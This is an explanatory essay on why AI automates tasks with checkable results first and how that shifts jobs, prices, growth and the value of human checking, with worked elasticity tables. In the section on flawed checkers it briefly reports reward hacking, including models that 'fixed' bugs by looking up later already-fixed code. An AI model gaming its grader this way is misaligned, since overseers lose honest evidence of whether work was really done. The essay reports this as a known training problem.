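# Economic returns when tasks with checkable outcomes are automated first

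## What makes a result cheap to check, and why machines learn such tasks first

A programmer can test a sorting function and know within seconds whether it works. A company that adopts a new business strategy waits years to see how profits change, and even then its directors may disagree about whether the strategy or the wider economy was the cause. Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced fastest on work whose results can be checked quickly and clearly, such as programming, mathematics and finding security flaws in software. Progress has been slower in strategy and management.

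A checkable task is one whose result people can judge right or wrong quickly, cheaply and with little dispute. Judgment work is work whose quality shows late, provokes dispute, or is visible only to an experienced person. Checking cost is the time and money needed to establish that a result is good enough to use. If machines take over checkable tasks first, those tasks get cheaper while judgment work stays expensive, and who gains depends on how much of each a job or product contains. Checkable tasks are likely to go first because of the way engineers train AI systems.

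### How a score trains a model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text that people wrote. A later stage, reinforcement learning, resembles practice. Barber and Denain describe it in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers. An engineer writes a task, which consists of an instruction, such as "fix this bug", and a grader, usually a program, that checks whether the result is right. The model attempts the task many times in a software environment where it can run code or click through a copy of a website, and the grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make whatever the high-scoring attempts did more likely, and the cycle repeats.

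A model can learn to fix a bug from the scores on its attempts, without being told how, but only if the scores separate better attempts from worse ones. When every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt passes, the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts to succeed, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

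Training this way takes many attempts. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, from a company that sells training tasks, uses the 64 attempts per task from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and assumes that a laboratory reuses each task five times. That makes 320 attempts per task, or 3.2 million for 10,000 tasks. If running a test suite costs a tenth of a cent, grading them all costs $3,200. If an expert paid $60 an hour has to spend ten minutes on each attempt, grading costs $32 million and takes about 267 years of full-time work. Mechanize puts the computing for a long attempt at $7.50, or $24 million in total, which is less than the human graders would cost. The company has a commercial reason to estimate computing costs high, since it argues that expensive computing deserves expensive tasks, but a lower estimate would make human grading an even larger share of the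 total cost.

Writing the grader is a one-time expense, spread over every attempt at the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, or between 63 cents and $6.25 per attempt over 320 attempts. Laboratories began with mathematics and code, where graders were easiest to obtain. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that training on automatically verifiable rewards had become a major new stage in building a model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Suppliers have since moved into office work such as expense reports and spreadsheets.

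### What makes a task easy to check

A Sudoku puzzle takes much longer to solve than to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei calls this verifier's law and says a task is verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the solution's real quality, and solutions are easy to rank, so that a near miss scores higher than a poor attempt. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons meets all five conditions, and Google's AlphaEvolve system works on such problems by proposing answers and measuring them. A business strategy is much harder to verify because people disagree on what success means, wait years for the result, and then cannot separate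 it from luck.

Some results take a person about as much work to check as to produce, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers. Others are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose in a second that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet is good for them.

People can make a result easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key lets a grader mark a competition problem at a glance, and a good test suite can check code in seconds when reading it would take an afternoon. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the question is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones makes marking easier, but the grader still has to check obscure answers.

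Building a good checker takes expert judgment. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a checker for AI systems that operate websites and programs as a person would. Whether such a system has completed its task is often arguable, but the checker agreed with human judges as often as the judges agreed with one another. It almost never passed a failed attempt, while an older checker, WebVoyager, passed at least 45 percent of them. When the researchers asked an AI agent to build a checker on its own, it reached 70 percent of the quality of the experts' checker in 5 percent of the time, but it struggled to find the most important design decisions.

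Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a flawed checker can teach a model to exploit its flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention models that "fixed" a bug by looking up the later version of the code in which a person had already fixed it. Even programming, the standard example of a checkable task, has worse checks than its reputation suggests. *Veritas* (2026), which is about writing checkers automatically, cites a review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software bugs. They flagged 61.1 percent for tests that could reject a valid solution.

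According to Karpathy's *Verifiability*, an AI system can practice a task if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are feasible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). The reset condition adds to Wei's list. When a company sells a subsidiary, the price it receives is objective and easy to check, but the company cannot take the subsidiary back and try another buyer. Where a task fails these conditions, Karpathy expects AI to depend on skill that happens to carry over from elsewhere, or on imitating people, which Karpathy considers a weaker method.

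### Checkable by whom, and when

People call a task "checkable" whether its results can be checked during training, on delivery, or only after a fault has done harm, though a task can be checkable at one of these times and not at another. During training, a laboratory needs an automatic score, which it can compute from stored answers. On delivery, a buyer needs to judge one particular result, usually without a stored answer.

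Barber and Denain describe training tasks like finding the five-year growth rates of thirty companies, set in a copy of a Bloomberg financial data terminal, in which the grader compares the model's figures with correct ones. That works well in training, but an analyst who asks about thirty new companies has no list of correct figures and can be sure of the answer only by looking the numbers up again, which is the work the analyst wanted to avoid.

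Wei observes that a layperson can quickly tell whether a website works. A customer only has to check once, on delivery, but a laboratory cannot pay people to click through three million attempts, so making websites stays out of reach for large-scale training until someone builds an automatic checker.

Security flaws are the obvious example of faults that show up after harm. A program can pass every test its author wrote, satisfy the customer, and still contain a flaw that nobody notices until an attacker uses it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models automation as limited by scarce human time for checking, and its cost of checking covers the whole period in which an error lies undetected and someone remains liable for it. For a program that takes an hour to review, that cost may include years of risk for the firm that signs off on it.

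Training AI systems to score highly on a task can make them very good at it without making their output safe to buy unchecked. Whether a customer can do without an expert depends on what checks are available at delivery and who pays for errors they miss.

### From written rules to scored results

Earlier computers took over work in a different order. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly were routine, while medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing people were not. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check were also nonroutine, though most adults do them easily without being able to say how. In US data from 1960 to 1998, industries that computerized quickly used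 less labor on routine tasks and more on nonroutine analysis and communication. The paper's model could account for 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

Karpathy argues that the best predictor of how computers will affect a job has changed since the 1980s, from whether someone can specify the work as a procedure to whether someone can verify the result.

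The newly automatable tasks are those that people can score but cannot write rules for. Nobody has written down the rules for finding a new proof or repairing an unfamiliar program, so both are nonroutine by the 2003 definition. A proof checker or a test suite can still score the outcome, which is enough for training. Selling is harder to classify. Its outcome is clear, since the customer either buys or does not, but a salesperson cannot replay the same conversation with the same customer. Managing people has neither a clear score nor a second try, so it remains hard to automate.

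Diagnosis and contract drafting have shifted too, but for a different reason. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, summarize work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI learns from examples the know-how that people cannot put into rules. This does not require a score for each attempt, so AI can become useful at a task whose results remain hard to check, and the buyer still needs someone to check them.

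Much clerical work ranks as automatable both by how feasible it is to train AI to do it and by older scores of AI exposure. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used a language model to rate 17,951 tasks from a US government catalog of occupations on eight features that make reinforcement learning feasible, including how people can verify the result and whether software can simulate the setting. The 43.9 percent of tasks that need a physical body scored zero. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76.1 out of 100, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. The older scores estimate how much of an occupation's work language models can already help with, and they differ from this ranking for some less expected jobs. Power plant operators and air traffic controllers rank high on trainability and low on the older scores, while chief executives and musicians show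 the reverse.

The index is a loose measure of checkability, however. It averages the eight ratings, so a task with the lowest possible mark for verification and the highest for everything else would score 87.5, well above data entry. In practice the ratings mostly rise and fall together. Still, mental health counselors come out slightly above the median, and the outcome of therapy is the authors' own example of something that professionals dispute. (Manual jobs, with their zeros, pull the median down, which explains part of this.)

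### How far the rule reaches

Verifier's law is a rule of thumb, since nobody has measured verifiability and ease of training in a way that could show one is proportional to the other. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks that could have proved the claim wrong.

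The line between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't also moves. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Will Brown (2026), a researcher at the company Prime Intellect, explains how to train on tasks without a clean right answer, using written scoring guides and language models as judges. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that machine checking will spread from proofs and code to the rest of knowledge work, so that a document might arrive with a list of properties that several AI systems have confirmed. The reliability of such a list depends on how often those systems make the same mistakes.

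Laboratories also choose what to train on. Philipp Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that Karpathy attributes the jump in chess ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to what was included in the training data. Chess was just as easy to check before the jump. In the theoretical model of *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), doing a task produces data that make machines better at it, and a small group of data-rich tasks can be automated quickly while the wider economy still relies mostly on people.

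The work also has to be worth automating. Barber and Denain heard of a $300,000 price for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. If automation saves $5 each time someone does the task, the savings cover that price after 60,000 repetitions. That rules out much rare work, and low wages have the same effect because they reduce the saving per task.

Liability, privacy and habit may limit the use of AI even when the technology is ready. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of US workers which of their tasks they use AI for. The older exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of compliance and privacy rules or modest technical skills. Clerks are at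 the top of the trainability ranking, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have yet to test against actual automation. Bick and colleagues also found no task for which more than 70 percent of the workers who do it use AI, and for most tasks the share was below half. Much of the difference in use is therefore between people who do nearly the same work, and how checkable the task is can explain little of that difference.

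## How automating part of the work changes jobs, prices and income

When a machine takes over part of a job, each unit of the product needs less labor and costs less to make. If the price falls too, buyers want more units. An industry can therefore end up with more or fewer workers, depending on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price.

### A software feature as an example

Suppose a company pays 100 for the labor in a new software feature, with 60 going to writing the code and 40 to deciding what to build and reviewing the result. AI now writes code that passes its tests, a checkable task, for 6. Deciding and reviewing require judgment and still cost 40 in labor, so the feature now costs 46.

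Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. If competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving, the price falls from 100 to 46. How many more features buyers then order depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If this elasticity, e, stays constant, the number of features grows by a factor of 0.46^(−e). Each feature needs 40 percent of the old labor, so employment as a fraction of its old level is:

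0.40 × 0.46^(−e)

At a demand elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same total as before and get 2.17 times as many features. Employment still falls to 87 percent of its old level, because 13 percent of that spending now goes to the AI supplier. Employment grows only if the elasticity exceeds about 1.18. If the AI were free, the threshold would be 1.

The share of the saving that sellers pass on to buyers matters much more than the price of the AI. If sellers keep half the saving, the price they charge falls only to 73, and employment grows only if the elasticity of demand exceeds about 2.9, which would be unusually high for a whole industry.

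AI output may also need extra checking. If checking the AI's code adds 20 of labor per feature, the feature costs 66 and uses 60 of labor. The threshold barely changes, to about 1.23, because the checking raises the price but also employs people. With the extra checking, employment also changes less, whether it rises or falls.

| Price elasticity of demand | Full pass-through | Half pass-through | Full pass-through, 20 of extra checking |
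|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 47 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 87 | 55 | 91 |
| 1.5 | 128 | 64 | 112 |
| 2.0 | 189 | 75 | 138 |
| Elasticity needed to keep employment at 100 | 1.18 | 2.9 | 1.23 |

*Employment after automation, with the old level set at 100.*

The relevant elasticity is that of the whole industry, because a single company that cuts its price wins customers from its rivals and may need more programmers even when the industry needs fewer. Once every company has the same AI, only new demand for software can create jobs. That demand may weaken as people get most of the software they want, and nineteenth-century cotton weaving provides long-run evidence on whether this happens. Measured software prices roughly indicate how much of the saving from AI buyers receive.

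The totals in the table also don't show who does the work. At an elasticity of 1.5 with full pass-through, deciding and reviewing grow from 40 to 128, while writing code by hand disappears. If former code writers can all become reviewers, wages need not change. If good reviewers are scarce and their wage rises by half, a feature costs 66, buyers order 1.87 times as many as before automation, and total working hours fall to 75 percent of the old level. Total pay rises to 112 percent of the old level but goes to fewer people.

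### Which tasks stay together in one job

The example assumes that a company can hand the code to a machine and leave the rest to a person. In many jobs that split is expensive. Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy* that one person ends up diagnosing a patient, filing the paperwork and reassuring the family because dividing the tasks among specialists would mean coordinating them. The economist Ronald Coase gave the same reason in 1937 for why companies exist, when everyone could instead contract with everyone else in the market. AI may lower the cost of coordination enough to make splitting some of these jobs worthwhile.

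Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that estimates based on tasks go wrong because employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks. In their model a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a worker with one of them or do it alone. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes one over and the job shrinks. Workers then lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough, as in the upper rows of the table. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so the worker keeps the whole job and AI makes them better at it.

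Accounting has examples of both. *The task is not the job*, in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, cites a 2013 study that estimated a 94 percent chance of accountants and auditors being automated. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that their number will grow by 5 percent through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks will fall by 6 percent. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which a company can easily separate from other work. Accountants also interpret tax law for each client, sign the audit and carry the legal risk. These figures illustrate the theory but cannot confirm it, because they are projections and the two occupations also differ in schooling and licensing.

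AI could split up the programmer's job or leave it whole. If a reviewer has to write much of a program to understand it, one person is best placed to do both. If a product manager can describe a feature and AI can write and test it, much of the programmer's job can be divided between them. In a July 2026 talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano called this unbundling a bigger threat to workers than automation. Once AI does most of a job's tasks, many more people may be able to do the rest, and pay falls. Garicano expects prices to collapse fastest for jobs made up of "clean, verifiable tasks", unless strong demand, regulation or a preference for human service protects them. He expects such jobs to be only a few percent of the total. His forecast is uncertain because, as he acknowledged, there is little good research on which bundles of tasks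 will survive.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that bundling tasks may also preserve a senior job while the less expert job that used to supply the automated task disappears. In the software example, a senior developer who already reviews code might instruct the AI to produce it, and the company would no longer need the junior developer who used to write it.

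There is some evidence that the arrangement of tasks affects where companies use AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI tends to carry out steps in unbroken runs, and that it does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered through it. One likely reason is that every handover between a person and a machine takes time. Writing code, running its tests and fixing the failures form a convenient run because each step follows from the last and the tests are automatic.

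### Spending the saved time on better work

A company may also keep the same number of hours and use them to make a better product. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had become brittle in the cold. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the accident to describe production in which one bad part can ruin the whole. Imas applies this idea to single jobs in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, using the example of a programmer whose code only partly works.

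*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) calculates the value of a product by multiplying together the quality of each task that goes into it. A worker has a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others. Suppose a job has four tasks of ten hours each, and spending a third more time on a task raises its quality by 10 percent. If a machine does one task as well as the worker did, the worker has 13 hours and 20 minutes for each of the other three. The product becomes 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, times as valuable for the same working hours. Part of that gain can go to the worker, so income from labor can rise while machines take over some tasks.

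The multiplication can also delay automation. A machine that does one task badly lowers the value of all the other tasks, so a company may do better to wait until the machine is good enough and then automate several tasks at once. Machines can improve steadily for years while employment barely changes, and then companies reorganize the work quickly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that AI exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another, because the scores just add up the tasks.

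This protection depends on what the worker can do with the extra time. If another hour of review hardly improves a feature, or buyers won't pay for the improvement, the company has reason to cut hours, as in the software example. Workers also differ in what they are good at. In Freund and Mann's model (*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, 2026), the remaining tasks matter more once a machine takes one over, so automation hurts people who were best at the automated task and helps people who are good at the rest. Freund and Mann project that moderate exposure to generative AI benefits workers on average.

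### Unlimited software in a limited economy

The work other than coding costs 40, so the software feature costs at least that much however cheap the code becomes. Once AI writes the code for 6, halving the price of AI saves only 3 out of 46. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link, and weak links also limit the output of a whole economy.

The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below 1, the inputs need each other. In the standard formula for combining tasks, output raised to the power (s−1)/s equals a sum with one term per task, and each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of income. When s is below 1, the power is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output becomes unlimited. If the task's share of income was a, the rest of the sum is 1−a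 of its old size, and solving for output shows that it rises by a factor of:

(1−a)^(−s/(1−s))

Software is about 2 percent of US output. If s, the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods, is 0.5, unlimited software would raise total output by about 2 percent. The gain would be 8 percent with s at 0.8, 20 percent at 0.9 and infinite at 1. The 2 percent share may leave out some of the software that banks, carmakers and other companies write for themselves, but with a 4 percent share and s at 0.5, the gain would be only about 4 percent.

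Much therefore depends on s. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes unlimited software worth less than 1 percent of output. For substitution between labor and capital (machines, buildings and software), they cite a review of many studies with an average estimate of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that substitution between tasks must be harder than substitution between labor and capital. None of these estimates measures how easily software replaces everything else, but a gain of 8 or 20 percent would require it to do so much more easily than labor and capital replace each other.

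Automating more of the economy gives larger gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, discusses Jones's calculations for that journal. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, which Jones counts as half of all inputs, output would rise by 19 percent, which matches the formula with s at 0.2. Output would double with s at 0.5 and be eight times as large with s at 0.75. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever displaced office workers would produce in other jobs.

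The history of computers supports a low value of s. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desktops as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income paid to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses kept buying more computing power, but its price fell faster than the quantity grew. The rise in the 1990s also fits the model, because computers were then spreading to new tasks, which raises their share of income.

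When automation makes some tasks cheap, income shifts from those tasks to the ones that remain scarce. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how services whose productivity hardly improves get steadily more expensive, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A barber gives about as many haircuts an hour as a century ago, but has to earn a wage that competes with jobs where productivity has grown, so the price of a haircut rises relative to that of a shirt. In the software example, deciding and reviewing go from 40 percent of the feature's cost to 87 percent, even though people do them the same way as before.

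The same effect could eventually slow the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which people always do 5 percent of tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. With s at 0.3, output ends up about 3.6 times as large, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do. Their examples of lasting human work include calming a patient with dementia, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. Some weak links, such as rewiring, are hard for machines because the work is physical, even though an inspector can check the result fairly easily.

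### Estimating future growth from past automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In their model, companies give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When the cost of a machine falls gradually to that of a worker, switching saves nothing at first because the two cost the same. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year or more in US private business. At that rate, a machine that only matches a worker today will be about twice as productive as the worker in twenty years. AI that writes code for 6 instead of 60 fits this pattern less well, since most of its saving comes at once.

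They estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, the US would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity by 2023. This is the growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but the other tasks would have limited output.

No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, the share of automated tasks in private business was about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

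Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation happened. If it was really half as fast, the lower bound on the productivity gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the evidence that improving machines drove growth disappears. In a January 2026 draft, they called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. By March they still had not repeated the exercise enough times to estimate its error.

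To simulate the future, they add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", after the rapid improvement in computer chips. In the January draft, output was only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040. In the March draft, growth reached 2.5 percent a year by 2075 under the historical pattern and close to 10 percent by 2040 in the faster simulation. Jones's slides from May show growth rising slowly from 2 to 3 percent a year under the historical pattern and reaching 13 percent in the faster simulation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates the 13 percent to 2040. Growth speeds up gradually in every version, but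 the numbers have changed too much between versions to be used as forecasts.

### How quickly the remaining tasks could go

Many people in AI expect much faster growth than this. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts Jones's model but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because AI might automate the weak links in quick succession. Earlier machines each did one kind of work, so automation spread slowly from task to task, but systems that learn many tasks could take over a large number of them within a few years. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The blogger expects robots to match people at general labor by about 2030, after which a shortage of energy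 would limit growth more than a shortage of workers. The elasticity of substitution would then no longer much affect the speed of growth.

In Jones's model, growth also becomes explosive once machines do every essential task. The disagreement is over how soon that could happen.

Automating the remaining tasks soon after the first would also change the outlook for jobs. In the software example, with an elasticity of 1.5 and full pass-through, automating the writing raises employment from 100 to 128. Suppose AI then takes over most of the deciding and reviewing at a cost of 3 per feature, which leaves 10 of labor per feature. The price falls to 19 and employment falls to 121. If labor per feature falls to 2 at the same AI cost, employment falls to 55. An industry can therefore add workers for years and then lose them as its last human tasks are automated.

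The blogger's main evidence for fast automation is the research group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown rapidly. But METR has mostly measured software tasks with automatic scoring, so its results are weaker evidence about tasks that are hard to score. Jones's example of slow automation is driving, which is still being automated more than two decades after the US defense research agency DARPA held a desert race for self-driving cars in 2005.

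Farboodi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the last tasks to be automated slowly. In their model, tasks that are linked closely enough by the data they share all become automated eventually, even if they are poor substitutes for one another. But the share of tasks left to people shrinks along a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If it took ten years to fall from 40 percent to 20 percent, it might take twenty more to reach 10 percent and another forty to reach 5 percent. This slow finish would not necessarily help workers, because when the model lets the stock of machines grow, output grows explosively while wages stagnate in the long run.

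## What happens when producing is cheap and checking is not

In the software example, each feature needed a fixed amount of review, and the company could hire as many reviewers as it needed, though perhaps at a higher wage. Unlimited hiring becomes less realistic as AI output grows. A company can double what its AI produces within a day by renting more computers, but a good reviewer takes years to train.

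### Two costs and four zones of work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, compares two costs for each task. The cost of having a machine do the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result follows a different formula:

checking cost = checker's wage × time until errors show ÷ checker's experience

A compiler reports an error in code within milliseconds, so checking for such errors costs almost nothing. A venture capital investment takes years to succeed or fail, and the formula counts the whole wait as a cost. Experts can often tell how a piece of work will turn out without waiting, which lowers the cost of checking, but they also charge more. If a checker with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but earns eight times the wage, each check costs twice as much.

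A company automates a task if a machine costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its checking budget, the most it is willing to spend on this. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Can a machine do it cheaply? | Can someone check it affordably? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Proving a theorem in a form that a proof-checking program can read |
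| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a large program that has to withstand attackers for years |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Rewiring a renovated building, where an inspector can test the circuits |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Negotiating a merger, where nobody learns what another negotiator would have achieved |

The large program is in the runaway risk zone because its security is hard to check. A customer can test in an afternoon whether its buttons work, so the buttons are in the safe zone. A company that tests only the buttons may therefore think all of its AI's work is safe.

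The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe zone, and the model counts only AI work in that zone as useful output. Some of the work outside it uses resources without giving people what they wanted. If AI does 100 units of work, people can check 60 of them, and a tenth of the other 40 fail in this way, then 4 units are waste that nobody has noticed yet.

Companies may use AI in the runaway risk zone anyway. Suppose that checking an AI-drafted contract costs $200 and removes a 5 percent chance of a $10,000 loss. The check is worth doing because it prevents an expected loss of $500. A company that bears the whole loss will pay for the check, but one that bears only a quarter of it would spend $200 to save $125, so it skips the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore favor strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would give companies a reason to check by making them pay for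 more of the harm they cause.

### Who gains when checking is scarce

Catalini and colleagues predict that the price of work that machines can do and anyone can measure will fall toward the cost of the computing it uses, however much education it once required. Income would move to experienced checkers, owners of data reliable enough to check results against, and firms that can accept liability. AI companies would then sell guaranteed results instead of software. A few large firms with enough money to cover failures might employ most of the best checkers.

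Checkers may not keep this income for long. Each correction an expert makes to an AI system's work becomes an example for training the next system. An expert would gain little by refusing the work, because another with similar knowledge would accept it. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. It suggests that much of the gain would eventually go to whoever owns the records of the corrections.

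Buyers also have to be willing to pay for checking. If they can't tell carefully checked work from unchecked work, they have no reason to pay extra for checking, and the cheaper unchecked work drives checked work out of the market.

Catalini and colleagues have not estimated their model on data. They predict that checkers will earn more, but the simplified version of the model that they solve holds wages and checking budgets fixed. They discuss rising wages only in extensions, which they sketch and plan to work out in a later version. The simplified version also assumes that the share of tasks machines can do cheaply grows in proportion to computing power. If machines can do 30 percent of tasks now, doubling computing power raises the share to 60 percent, and a second doubling raises it to 100 percent. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, automation finishes much more slowly.

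The checking formula is also a poor measure of risk. It gives the same cost whether an undetected error would lose $1,000 or $1 billion, if the wage, experience and wait are the same. An insurer would charge according to the size and probability of the loss.

### Older economics of measurement

The idea that people pay for guarantees when quality is hard to measure goes back at least to Yoram Barzel's *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982). Barzel observed that buyers and sellers rarely know exactly what they are trading, because finding out costs money. When apples in a bin all sell at one price, shoppers spend time looking for the best ones, but their searching doesn't improve the apples. Barzel explained several common business practices as ways to avoid this waste. If a seller keeps quality uniform under a brand name, shoppers have no reason to pick through the goods.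 A warranty lets the buyer discover faults by using the product, which is often cheaper than inspecting it before the sale.

An AI company that guarantees its results is offering a warranty. Warranties work well for washing machines because the owner notices when one breaks and a repair costs little. They would work less well for AI-written legal advice if the client never finds out it was wrong, or for security software if a single failure costs more than the seller owns.

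*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. Most jobs contain several tasks that compete for the worker's time, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a programmer divides 40 hours a week between writing features, which the employer can count, and preventing faults, which it can't. On a fixed salary, the programmer might spend 30 hours on features and 10 on preventing faults. With a bonus for each feature, the programmer earns more by writing features than by preventing faults, and so spends less time on prevention. If the lost hours would have prevented more damage than the extra features are worth, the employer is better off without the bonus.

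Reinforcement learning resembles a job paid entirely by bonus. An employer can drop the bonus and rely on a salaried worker to be conscientious, but reinforcement learning needs scores. Engineers therefore have to measure more of what matters or accept that training will not reward the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended grouping tasks by how easily the employer can measure them, so that strong incentives for one worker don't harm work that is hard to measure. Giving checkable tasks to machines and the rest to people follows the same logic, but as with Garicano's weak and strong bundles, it works only where splitting the job costs little.

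### When output grows faster than the number of checkers

In the equations of Catalini and colleagues, whether a task is affordable to check does not depend on how much of it machines do. Doubling the AI's work on a task that is affordable to check therefore doubles the checked output without adding any hours of checking. They write that real checkers would run out of time and check only a sample, but the equations leave this out.

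Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, offers a formula that includes it. Gan separates execution, which means producing a first version of the output, from evaluation, which means judging whether it is correct and fit for use. If machines can check a share m of the output, then:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human checking capacity ÷ human checking needed)

The ratio is capped at 1 when capacity exceeds what is needed. In Gan's example, machines check 20 percent of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If output doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40 percent. Output that machines can check completely stays fully checked at any volume.

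When output doubles from 100 pieces to 200, the number checked rises from 60 to 80, while the number unchecked triples from 40 to 120. To keep the checked share at 60 percent, a company would have to double its human checking capacity or raise the share that machines check from 20 to about 47 percent. As output grows further, the share that a fixed number of people can check shrinks toward zero, and the total checked share approaches m, the share that machines check.

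The formula leaves out how many unchecked pieces contain errors and which pieces people should check first. A reviewer who starts with the riskiest ones can prevent more than 40 percent of the harm. Review capacity can also change. Companies can hire reviewers, but they may later run short of experienced ones if junior workers no longer get enough practice.

Gan tests part of this on the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. Reviews grew even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859, partly because since 2025 the organizers have required every submission to have at least one author registered as a reviewer. Each paper has received about four reviews since 2021, up from three in 2019, whereas reviews per paper would have fallen if the number of reviewers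 had stayed fixed.

The evidence on review quality is mixed. The average review grew from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022, then shrank to 439 by 2026. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgment, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.77 to 3.62. Most of that drop occurred by the 2023 conference, whose papers were due before ChatGPT's release, so AI-written papers cannot explain much of it.

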